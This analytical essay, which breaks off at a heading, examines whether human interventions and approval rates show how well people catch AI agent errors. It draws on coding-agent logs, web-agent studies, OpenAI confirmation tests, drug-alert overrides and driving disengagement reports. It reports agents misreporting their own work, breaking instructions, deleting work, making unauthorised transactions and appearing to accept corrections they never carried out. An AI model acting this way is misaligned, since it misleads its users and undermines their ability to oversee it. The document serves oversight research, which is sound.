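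The interruptions in SWE-chat provide a rough check on Anthropic's 39% figure for plans. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to present a finished plan, although such steps made up 0.1% of all tool calls. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect the agent just before it starts changing code. SWE-chat contains 2,966 of these steps. If the overall interruption rate applies throughout the data, between a third and a half of the plans ended in an interruption, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure. This crude estimate suggests that some of the interruptions counted in SWE-chat are rejected plans.

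The two sources differ on whether Claude Code pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does, with the widest gap on complex tasks. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising and do not explain it.

The most likely cause of the difference is that the two groups counted different things. Baumann and colleagues illustrate clarification with a dedicated tool that shows the user a set of options. An agent can also end its turn with a question in ordinary text, which a count of tool uses would miss. Anthropic had Claude read completed turns and sort the reasons for stopping into categories, which would catch questions in any form. These categories also cover much more than clarification in the narrow sense. In 35% of cases Claude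 stopped to offer a choice between approaches, in 21% to gather test results or other diagnostic information, and in 12% to request passwords or access.

The samples also differ. SWE-chat's sessions come from volunteers working on public code, and about 16% are from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. Its typical turn is shorter, at about 20 seconds, which leaves less time for questions to arise. Agents in SWE-chat asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the request was to write code, but in 2.7% when it was to explain or test code, so a different mix of tasks could change the overall question rate considerably.

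SWE-chat also misses some failures, because the tool publishes a session only when the developer commits code (saves it to the project's history). If a developer gives up and discards everything, which may be the most decisive intervention available, the session never enters the data.

### Errors that count only if someone objects

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, tried to count problems instead of interventions. They analysed 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from the first release of SWE-chat and the rest from chats that developers had saved with another tool, SpecStory, and published. A language model looked for breakdowns between developer and agent, and a second pass removed any that the conversation did not support. That left 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

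The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, misreported its own work in 23% and wrote faulty code in 18%. Some episodes fit more than one category. In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust. In 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

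The count includes an error only if the developer objected to it. It therefore omits problems that developers fixed without comment or never noticed. The same agent would appear to make many errors with a careful developer and none with one who accepted everything. The rule also affects the severity figures, because an error that goes unnoticed has more time to do harm than one the developer objects to in the next message.

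The conversation showed a resolution in only 9.33% of the study's episodes. The outcome of the rest is unknown, partly because people report failures more readily than they confirm success. In 91.49% of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. This figure can't show how often agents correct themselves, because the study excluded episodes in which an agent noticed and repaired its own mistake before anyone complained.

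Tang and colleagues found that episodes per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while a growing share of episodes involved broken instructions or false progress reports. The fall may be because agents made fewer mistakes or because developers objected to fewer of them. The growing share of false reports is worrying whatever the cause, because the study could count only those that developers caught.

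The study also shows that the rate depends heavily on the definition. In command-line sessions, mostly from SWE-chat, Tang and colleagues found about five episodes per 100 user turns. They cite a pushback rate of 41% for that first release of SWE-chat, eight times as high. Some of the difference arises because a single episode may include several complaints. Much of the rest is probably ordinary back-and-forth that only one method counts as friction.

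### Copilot and Codex

A far larger log comes from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, although Microsoft has published only summary figures from it. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions from one week in June 2026. The median turn lasted 63 seconds, close to Anthropic's figure of 45. The agent initiated 87% of the calls to the language model, but this mostly reflects how such agents are built, since one user message sets off a chain of calls.

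In sessions with more than one turn, the user was typically idle for about 80% of the time. Users presumably spent some of that time reading carefully and some of it away from their work. The data has no prompt text, code or command details, so nobody could use it to judge whether an intervention was right.

Copilot also has a cloud version that works on its own and submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that the project's developers can accept (merge), discuss or close. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 of these pull requests. In 42% of them, developers sent the agent back to do more work, a median of two times.

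The 58% overstates how often people left the agent's work alone, because Sohail and colleagues counted only comments addressed to the agent as interventions. In 38% of the merged requests without such a comment, a developer had added changes of their own. Including those changes raises the intervention rate for merged requests from 48% to 68%. One developer silently closed a request in which Copilot had edited 14 files, then solved the problem by editing two. This counts as "no intervention", although the developer took over the task and quite possibly caught an error.

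Developers merged 78% of the requests in which they had asked the agent to revise its work and 62% of the others. The difference cannot all be attributed to their feedback, because developers may comment on work they think is worth saving and close the rest without comment. Among requests with at least one intervention, the median number of interventions was two for both merged and unmerged requests, which suggests that additional rounds did little to increase the chance of a merge.

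Sohail and colleagues also read 20 requests in detail, chosen to illustrate different patterns. By their classification, 12 of the 36 interventions pointed out a failure, an unfinished task or a misunderstanding. Another 16 suggested a different design or added a requirement missing from the original request. Even correct interventions did not always carry over to later attempts. One developer asked the agent to change a name, closed the request and assigned the task again. The agent made the same mistake in its second attempt. The developer then rewrote the task's title to make the name clear, but the agent still got the name wrong in its third attempt.

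Developers gave similar reasons for stepping in when surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). In that survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, mainly when the agent departed from the task's intent, scope or direction. These are self-reports, and people may overestimate how closely they watch.

The nearest public figure for Codex is about code review. Amplifying (2026), a site that tracks coding agents, found that 3.5% of merged Codex pull requests had a GitHub review on record before the merge. Developers may have read some of the others, since someone working alone can read a change and merge it without filing a review. A review on record may also be only a glance. Tang and colleagues do not report a separate intervention rate for Cursor, a popular AI code editor that supplied many of the sessions they studied.

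### Whether more interruptions mean better oversight

Anthropic infers from its interruption rates that experienced users actively monitor their agents. A person has to be present to interrupt an agent, so the rates show that these users have not walked away, but not that they catch a larger share of errors.

The table shows three hypothetical users with 1,000 turns each. The interruption rates come from Anthropic's study, and the numbers of real errors are invented. The table counts every interruption in the 32% group as a caught error, which is a generous assumption.

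| | New user | Experienced user, same error rate | Experienced user, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Errors caught | 16 | 29 | 29 |
| Real errors | 32 | 32 | 116 |
| Errors missed | 16 | 3 | 87 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 91% | 25% |

The two experienced users have identical logs, even though one has become an excellent supervisor and the other misses more than five times as many errors as the beginner. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, so the second case is a real possibility.

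Anthropic presents the rise in interruptions by customers as a sign of healthy supervision, and the fall in interventions by its staff as a sign that the agent needs less supervision. Both may be true, since the two trends use different measures and cover different people. But if good oversight can accompany either a rise or a fall, the direction of the trend doesn't show how good the oversight is.

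SWE-chat (Baumann et al.) tests this more directly by comparing sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code ("vibe coding") with those in which people wrote some or all of it. Interruption rates ranged only from 3.5% to 5.2% across the groups, and pushback stayed close to 46%. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded work, about three times the rate of 0.15 where people and agents shared the writing. The rate was 0.12 where people wrote everything.

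The comparison is limited because the scanner looks for known patterns, and a single rule about automated build scripts produced a third of its findings. The groups may also have worked on different kinds of software. Nobody counted the flaws that users removed before committing, so the catch rate in each group is unknown. Still, these were silent defects that passed every check the developers made, and the rate of pushback did not reveal them.

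A user's expertise may matter more than how often they step in. In its June 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task at hand. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in success that could be confirmed from the log, compared with 4% of those with novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for the other groups. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt from experts and five per prompt from novices, so experts sent fewer messages for the amount of work done.

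This result fits the idea that a few well-informed corrections help more than many uninformed ones, but it is partly circular. Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them, so a person whose corrections worked would tend to be rated as an expert.

### What a log would need to yield a catch rate

To calculate a catch rate, an analyst needs a list of errors compiled without looking at how the user reacted. The obvious method is to have qualified graders judge a random sample of actions without seeing what happened afterwards. The sample has to include actions that ran under allow-rules or in bypass mode.

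The difficulty is scale. If 0.2% of actions are dangerous, graders must examine about 50,000 to find 100 dangerous ones. An automatic filter can reduce the work by picking out suspicious actions for closer study, provided that graders also examine a random sample of the rest. Each error then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimated catch rate = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here the sums run over all the errors that graders find, cᵢ is 1 if the user caught error i and 0 if not, and wᵢ is one divided by the probability that error i would enter the sample.

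Suppose a log has a million actions, of which 2,000 are dangerous. A filter flags 10,000 actions, including 1,600 of the dangerous ones, and graders check them all. The graders also check a random 10,000 of the 990,000 actions that the filter passed. They should find about four of the 400 dangerous actions it missed, and each of the four represents 99 actions in the estimate. Whether the user caught any one of the four therefore changes the estimated share of dangerous actions caught by about five percentage points, 99 times as much as for a dangerous action that the filter flagged.

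A set of known errors can't show how often people catch errors if it was collected from people's reactions. To test its automatic check, Anthropic assembled 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set is reasonable for that test, but it can't yield a catch rate for people. It consists of actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so the refusals are included because a person caught them, and errors that nobody noticed are missing.

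The log also has to record what the user did outside the chat. Baumann and colleagues tracked individual lines of code and found that only 59% of what agents wrote made it into a commit. People deleted most of the rest, sometimes to fix errors and sometimes as a matter of taste, so graders would need to see the deleted code to tell which. The log would also need the time of each correction and of any harm. Since some defects surface weeks later, it would have to link bug reports and reversed changes to the session that caused them.

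*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), a newer collection, contains 635,886 sessions from GitHub's cloud agents, nearly all of them Copilot, gathered without asking developers to install anything. It fills one of the gaps by including failed sessions and linking each session to its pull request, so abandoned work is no longer missing from the data. But it doesn't include the commits themselves or tie later events on a pull request to particular sessions, so an analyst would still have to work out which human change responded to which agent error.

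Privacy limits what any one log can include. Microsoft's log covers 3.2 million people but contains none of the text that a grader would need. SWE-chat includes that text for only 589 people, all of whom agreed to let strangers read their sessions.

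## Recorded interventions in web and computer-use agents

A web agent works in a browser. It reads a page, clicks, types or follows a link, and repeats this until it finishes the task. A computer-use agent does the same in other programs too. CowCorpus, a public collection of web-agent sessions, is much smaller than the coding logs, but it includes a snapshot of the page at every step, so an outsider can see what the user saw. OpenAI has published how often the agents in its consumer products ask for permission, but this doesn't measure how often users refuse.

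### Who stepped in, and how often

For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected CowCorpus from 20 people, who each did 20 tasks with CowPilot, a browser extension running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. Participants chose the other ten, and 58% of those were searches for information, which give the agent little chance to do lasting damage. CowPilot highlights each action on the page before carrying it out, and the user can let the action go ahead, pause the agent or take over.

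It is unclear how much of the work people did, because Guo and colleagues' figures conflict. They count 2,748 actions by the agent and 1,476 by people, a human share of 35%. But their averages per task imply only about 500 human actions, or 16% of the total. The two figures for the agent's actions roughly agree, so almost all of the discrepancy is in the human actions.

A single intervention can take several clicks, so neither share is a rate of intervention. In the subset of steps that Guo and colleagues used to train and test a predictive model, people intervened at about one step in eight. That subset leaves out the participants who hardly ever intervened, so the rate for all 20 would be lower. The one-in-eight rate also can't be compared with the interruption rates for coding agents, which are per turn, because one turn may contain dozens of steps.

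Participants had good conditions for catching errors. They were paid to work with the agent, and the average session lasted less than two minutes. They could also attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so some failed sessions are probably missing from the data. Some participants stopped the agent early on tasks they were repeating because of its earlier mistakes. Unlike a person using an agent for the first time, they knew what was about to go wrong.

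Guo and colleagues measured how often each participant intervened, how far into the task they did so, how many actions they took relative to the agent, and how often they gave control back. A clustering algorithm then sorted the participants into four groups.

| Pattern | How often they intervene | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | The agent finishes alone |
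| Takeover | Seldom | Late | The person tends to keep control and finish the task |
| Hands-on | Often, with many actions | Fairly late | Control passes back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | The person consistently hands control back |

The researchers had set the number of groups at four, so the algorithm would have produced four from almost any data. Twenty people are also too few to show that other users would divide the same way. Nor do the patterns show who supervised well. A hands-off user may have had an agent that made no mistakes, or may have missed every mistake it made. Someone who took over at the last step may have spotted an error, or may have found it quicker to click the button themselves.

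### Which interventions were error catches

Guo and colleagues group participants' reasons for intervening into errors, mismatches with the user's preferences, and help with difficult pages. These categories only partly match the distinction between interventions that catch errors and those that don't.

The interventions under the first heading come closest to catching errors. In one session, the agent picked a location filter from a menu before it had completed a product search. In others, it repeated the same useless action until the user stopped it. Correcting a wrong click in time catches an error, whereas ending a loop mostly saves time.

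The second heading combines two kinds of case. In some, the agent ignored a requirement the user had stated, such as shoes under $100, and correcting this in time counts as catching an error. In others, the user had asked for toothpaste without naming a brand and realised they cared about the brand only when they saw what the agent was choosing. The agent had followed the user's instructions, so the correction added a new one.

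On difficult pages, participants mostly solved CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors) and worked drop-down menus that the agent could not handle, rather than catching errors. But Guo and colleagues also include in this category people who took control to prevent a mistake, especially one they could not undo. Each of those interventions may have caught a real error or stopped the agent needlessly, and nobody can tell which without knowing what the agent would have done next.

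The study describes these reasons but doesn't count them, so it reports neither the number of errors caught nor the catch rate. Graders could probably work out both by using the snapshots to judge all of the agent's roughly 2,700 actions, which would be far less work than grading a coding log.

### Predicting when a user will step in

Guo and colleagues instead used the sessions to train language models to predict interventions, so that an agent could ask for help when its user was likely to intervene. Before each step, the model receives the task history, the current page and the agent's proposed action, and outputs either "ask the user" or "continue".

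The test set had 251 steps, and users had intervened at 37 of them. The counts in the table follow from the published rates.

| | Interventions predicted, of 37 | False alarms, of 214 | Steps classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicting an intervention | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 | 8 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and told to reason | 21 | 74 | 64.1% |

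The trained model found 22% of the interventions, and half of its alarms were correct. Its overall accuracy equals that of a rule that never raises an alarm. The reported improvement of 61.4% to 63.4% is in percentage points and is measured against untrained versions of the same models, which did far worse than that rule. Untrained Gemma raised an alarm at nearly nine in ten steps. Gemini, a general-purpose model with no training on these sessions, found more than twice as many interventions as the trained model but also raised many more false alarms.

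Guo and colleagues also devised a timing score, which rewards a prediction at the exact step and penalises early false alarms more heavily the earlier they come. Trained Gemma scored 0.303 and off-the-shelf Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.293, a difference that means little because the test included only 37 interventions.

Using such a model to catch errors has a more basic problem. Its training data records what people did, so if a user overlooked a wrong date, the data marks that step as one where the agent should continue. A model that learned this data perfectly would miss the kinds of errors users missed, and would alert them mainly in situations where they had already shown they would notice.

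### The 26.5% rise in ratings

Guo and colleagues then built versions of the model into the browser extension, which prompted the user only where the model expected an intervention. They invited the original 20 participants to try it, and four accepted. The 26.5% rise in rated usefulness is based on those four participants' ratings.

The figure is the average of participants' answers to six questions, each on a seven-point scale. The questions covered how much of the work participants had to do themselves, whether the effort of intervening was justified, whether intervening undercut the benefit of automation, how much in control they felt, how well the agent matched their preferences, and whether it saved them time. No question covered whether they had caught more errors, and the study does not compare the number of errors caught with the old and new versions.

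The rise is some evidence that people like being asked less often. The four rated the new version 5.75 out of 7 for avoiding unnecessary interruptions. But they had already done the ten standard tasks, and nobody repeated them with the old version for comparison, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The people who returned for a second round may also have been the ones who liked the agent most.

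The rating could be higher even if fewer mistakes were caught. The extension used customised versions of a smaller model, LLaVA 8B, and in the earlier test the general version of that model also found only 8 of the 37 interventions. If the customised versions did no better in live use, the extension failed to prompt these users at most of the moments when they would previously have stepped in. Fewer prompts would make the session smoother whether or not the agent was making mistakes.

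### How consumer agents create opportunities

In consumer products, the developer decides in advance when a person should be involved. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes a browser agent that asks for confirmation before critical actions and refuses some high-risk tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a similar design for Operator's successor, which asks before it finalises an action that affects the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email.

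The launch version also required the user to watch while the agent was on sensitive sites, such as email or a bank account. A feature called Watch Mode paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Watch Mode can establish that somebody is there, but not that they are reading the screen, and it does not help them recognise a mistake.

OpenAI advises users to take over the browser and enter passwords themselves instead of typing them into a message to the agent. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent*, the company said it does not collect or store what people type during these takeovers. Such takeovers are a normal part of the task, so counting every logged takeover as an intervention would mix routine logins with rescues of failed tasks.

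If ChatGPT Agent asks for feedback and receives none, it can in some cases go ahead anyway, according to its entry in the AI Agent Index, an online catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT. A user who is briefly away may therefore miss the chance to intervene, although purchases still need approval.

### How often the agent asks when it should

OpenAI tests whether its models ask the user for confirmation before actions that require it. The score, as OpenAI defined it in 2025, is the percentage of the time that the agent does so correctly. The newest figures appear to be in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). The table compares the results for Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, with those for the 2025 agent and those in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

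| | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 100% | 99.9% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 98% | 99% | 93% |

The differences are small, and the general category may not have covered the same actions each time. OpenAI also considered the 91% an underestimate because the test had wrongly marked many confirmations as failures.

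These rates give the share of relevant actions at which the user gets a chance to object, and they would be the same if every user clicked "yes" without reading. If an agent asks before 98% of wrong purchases, and the user notices the mistake 13.6% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers caught planted commands, then the prompts would prevent 13.3% of wrong purchases (0.98 × 0.136). Asking every time would raise that only to 13.6%. Real shoppers may well do better, since a price and a delivery address are easier to read than a line of code, but the published rates don't show how much better.

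The remaining 2% could also matter more than it seems. An agent may fail to ask because it has misunderstood what a button does, which also makes it more likely to be doing something wrong. If so, agents ask less often when a question would be most useful.

An agent can also achieve a high confirmation rate by asking about everything. OpenAI tracks unnecessary requests for confirmation separately, and its report on GPT-5.4 Thinking lists them among deceptive behaviours. Developers who build products on these models can also change the confirmation policy, so the tested rates may not apply to those products.

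OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, both with and without a written policy on when to ask. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks did not fall, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

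This is good evidence that a confirmation policy restrains a rash agent, but it does not show that people catch errors, because an agent that pauses has made no unauthorised transaction, whatever its user would have answered. Sol asked before 98% of financial transactions in the standard test but still had a 7.4% rate of unauthorised ones under more confusing conditions, so how reliably it asks may depend on how confusing the situation is.

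OpenAI's results on confirmation do not include how often users refuse, correct the agent or take over after it asks, and the company appears to publish no intervention rate for its browser agents. The usage-monitoring field of the AI Agent Index entry mentions only Watch Mode. Even a refusal rate would not show what share of the agent's errors users catch, which is also true for coding agents.

### Whether the agent carries out a changed instruction

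A user who speaks up still depends on the agent to act on what they say. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind* with InterruptBench, 165 tasks on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, a content management system and a map. For each task, a language model rewrote the request to omit a necessary detail, include a wrong one or add an unwanted condition, and wrote a message from the user correcting the request. The message arrived 60% of the way through the agent's original course of action, and the agent was scored on whether it achieved the corrected goal.

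Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models tested, succeeded at slightly more than half of the tasks. The percentages below come from the published case counts.

| The user's message | Success with the message | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a missing detail | 55% | 13% |
| Corrects a wrong detail | 54% | 2% |
| Removes an unwanted condition | 52% | 30% |

When the message added a missing detail, the other models succeeded in 22% to 44% of tasks. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, and further actions helped little. Interruptions seldom caused an agent to fail a task it would otherwise have completed. When the message added a detail, this happened in one to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model.

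The results do not show that Opus ignores 45% of corrections, because some of the tasks may have been too hard for it even with a correct request from the start. The comparison runs used only the faulty request, so isolating the effect of interruption would require a third set of runs in which the agent received the full, correct request at the beginning. The trials with several messages also lacked this comparison. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with three, but each message supplied information that the task required, so the rise does not show that frequent interruption helps an agent.

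Zou and colleagues also varied when the message arrived. Opus scored 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through and 47% when it came one-fifth of the way through. They report that weaker models did worse with late messages because they had more outdated work to undo. That is plausible, but the published results for two of these models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, are identical on every site at three of the four interruption points, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

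The benchmark resembles error correction, but the mistakes are in the user's request rather than the agent's work, and a script sends the correction at a fixed moment, so no one has to notice the mistake. The six models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle changes better. An order to stop is simpler than a change because the agent has nothing to rework, but agents have sometimes failed to obey such orders too.

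One of the failures would be hard for a user to spot. An agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user told it to start from Randyland instead. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" box and reported the times for the wrong route. Zou and colleagues note that an agent failing in this way may still acknowledge the new instruction, which would give the user good reason to think the correction worked.

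## Override records from hospitals and automated driving

An agent's log shows what its user did but rarely whether the user was right. Hospitals have better evidence about one narrow kind of decision, how doctors respond to drug-safety warnings, because researchers have reviewed these responses for more than twenty years and judged which ones were justified. Automated driving has a long public record of people taking over from test cars, and there is a detailed account of where the person in charge was looking in one fatal crash.

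### How drug-safety alerts work

In a computerised order-entry system, a doctor types a drug and a dose, and the software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of drug information. If it finds a problem, such as an excessive dose, a recorded allergy or a dangerous combination with another drug, it displays an alert. The doctor can cancel or change the order, or *override* the alert by confirming the order anyway. Some systems ask for a reason for the override.

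With alerts, the person proposes the action and the software warns against it, which is the reverse of a person supervising an AI agent. Overriding an alert is therefore like approving an agent's action, and heeding an alert is like refusing the action.

Doctors override most alerts. Van der Sijs's thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), reports that doctors at Erasmus MC, a Dutch hospital, complained that too many alerts were useless and admitted to overriding them without reading them. A 2006 literature review in the same thesis found override rates of 49% to 96%. The main exception was alerts about serious overdoses, of which doctors overrode about a quarter. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%, across 23 studies.

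*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi Arabian hospitals, where inpatient prescribing produced more than three alerts per drug ordered. Doctors overrode 95% of all alerts, and the records gave no reason for 37.7%.

That falls between the two approval rates Anthropic has reported for Claude Code's prompts, 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. The similarity is surprising because a drug alert appears when the software has found a specific reason for concern, whereas a coding agent's manual prompt may appear before an ordinary command. Doctors might therefore be expected to stop far more often than programmers.

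### Whether the overrides were right

To judge whether an override was appropriate, researchers write criteria for each type of alert, based on clinical guidelines. Pharmacists or doctors then read the patient's records and decide whether the override met the criteria. An override might be appropriate, for example, if the patient had already taken the same drug combination safely. Reviewers usually agree closely, which shows that they apply the criteria consistently but not that the criteria are correct. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

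One of those studies, of intensive care units at a US hospital, shows why an override rate means little without an assessment of whether the overrides were appropriate. The first two columns of figures in the table come from the study, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Subject of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts | Highest possible catch rate |
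|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 12 | 19% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 54 | 6% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 17 | 33% |
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 14 | 54% |
| Risk to older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | 2 | 98% |

The catch rate here is the share of correct warnings that doctors heeded. If o is the override rate and a is the share of overrides that were appropriate, it can be no higher than

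(1 − o)/(1 − o·a).

This is a maximum because it assumes that every heeded alert deserved to be heeded. Some of those responses may have been false stops.

Doctors overrode kidney and dose alerts at almost the same rate. They were right to override most of the kidney alerts. About half of the kidney alerts that reviewers examined concerned electrolytes such as potassium chloride, a type of alert that the hospital's previous software had not produced. More than half of the dose alert overrides were mistakes, so the main problem there was the doctors' response. With interaction alerts, both the warnings and the responses were a problem. The software sometimes warned about two blood thinners when the doctor was switching from one to the other, and doctors heeded at most a third of the interaction alerts that warranted a response.

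The share of appropriate overrides can also be misleading. For alerts about older patients, only 14.3% of overrides were appropriate, the lowest figure in the table, but doctors heeded nearly all of these alerts. When alerts are almost always right, most of the few overrides will be wrong.

These catch rates are rough. The reviewers judged only selected kinds of alert within each type, including just 41 dose overrides and 21 for older patients, and the alerts they didn't review may have been different. The rates also exclude dangerous orders that produced no alert.

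Inappropriate overrides appear to matter for patients. Five of the studies in the review looked for drug injuries, and all found more after inappropriate overrides. In the intensive care study, injuries were about six times as common after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones, although reviewers thought nearly all of the injuries could have had another cause.

Doctors did better with a system designed to leave out unimportant warnings. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 interaction alerts from such a system in primary care. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40%, and reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. Together, these figures imply a catch rate of at most 68%, about twice the figure for interaction alerts in intensive care. But the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode the most, and others may have been right more or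 less often.

Doctors can be right to override a correct alert, because the patient may need the drug anyway. In one study in the 2006 review, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override valid alerts. Van der Sijs therefore distinguishes between an appropriate alert and a useful one.

Doctors sometimes override alerts they have noticed. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors could override an alert only by contacting a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily. The pharmacist explained the danger in detail, but doctors still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. The override rate doesn't show whether they were right to continue.

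### Trials of fewer or better-ranked alerts

If poor alerts are part of the problem, removing them should help doctors notice the rest. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* summarises the best test of this, a randomised trial with 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched, one after another in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations.

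Patients received an average of 26.2 high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 administrations under the new system, compared with 35.6 before. The estimated reduction was 12% after adjusting for differences between units and patients. Intensive care stays also became shorter, and staff properly monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations.

This is good evidence for selective alerts, but it does not isolate the effect of showing fewer alerts. Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. Doctors in the other four went from no such alerts to a few, so some of the benefit may have come from introducing warnings. In addition, the main outcome was the number of risky drug combinations given, rather than the number of injuries.

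A change in the opposite direction gives weaker evidence. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) studied a hospital that replaced its own tailored software with a commercial system, which had much higher rates of both alerts and overrides. A review of 43 overridden alerts about drug combinations that doctors are supposed to avoid found no injuries, but with so few cases the true injury rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

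Choosing which alerts to remove is difficult because an alert that is useless to a heart specialist may give a surgeon new information. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists whether the hospital could turn off 24 frequently overridden alerts, and found few opportunities to do so safely.

Ranking alerts by severity keeps them all but tells the doctor which matter most. At one hospital in the 2006 review, doctors overrode 27% of high-level overdose alerts and 53% of low-level ones. For interaction alerts, the rates were much closer, at 85% and 93%. When van der Sijs added a level of seriousness to the text of alerts, doctors were better informed but overrode more of them. That may have been an improvement if the extra overrides were of minor alerts, so researchers testing a ranking system need to judge whether overrides were appropriate as well as count them.

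It is still unclear how much interaction alerts help patients overall. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which draws on studies up to the end of 2024, describes the benefit to patients as "unproven". An earlier US study found that electronic prescribing with decision support led to an 86% reduction in serious medication errors that nobody intercepted. But that figure includes the benefit of replacing illegible handwriting, and the hospital achieved it only after four and a half years of measuring errors and adjusting the software.

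### What California's disengagement reports count

A driver who supervises an automated car has a different task, because the car acts and the driver must notice when it is about to do something wrong. For more than a decade, California required companies that tested such cars on its public roads to report *disengagements* every year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, the former rule in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching off the automated mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. Companies also had to report the miles driven, the circumstances of each disengagement, and whether the car or a person initiated it.

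The last published set of reports covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", so a company's miles per disengagement shouldn't be treated as a safety score.

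One reason is that the count depends on how a company interprets the rule. The rule's text covers takeovers that safety "requires", which leaves room for judgement. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for replacing the rule describes it more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Two companies with identical cars and drivers could report very different numbers if one followed the text and the other followed the DMV's description.

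Driving conditions also vary, and a car has fewer chances to fail in a mile on an empty motorway than in a mile in a city centre. The reports leave out tests on private roads, in other states and in simulation. They also leave out driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can offer a car to the public.

The most serious flaw is that the takeover rate can improve when supervision gets worse. Suppose two cars each make 20 dangerous errors in 100,000 miles. The first car's driver takes over in time for 18 of them, and the second car's driver notices only five and takes over for those. The second car would appear more than three times as safe, although its driver missed 15 errors and the first driver missed two. A precautionary takeover also makes a car look worse, even if it prevents a crash.

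California updated its autonomous vehicle regulations on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV concluded that disengagement reports had not provided meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report takeovers made in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. The industry had asked for this change to avoid reporting routine deactivations, according to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

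The narrower definition should produce fewer irrelevant reports, but it still relies on the driver to notice a problem. It may also miss cases where the equipment works as designed but the design is inadequate. The DMV's February proposal also included reports of hard braking, which sensors can record whether or not anyone is watching.

### The Tempe crash

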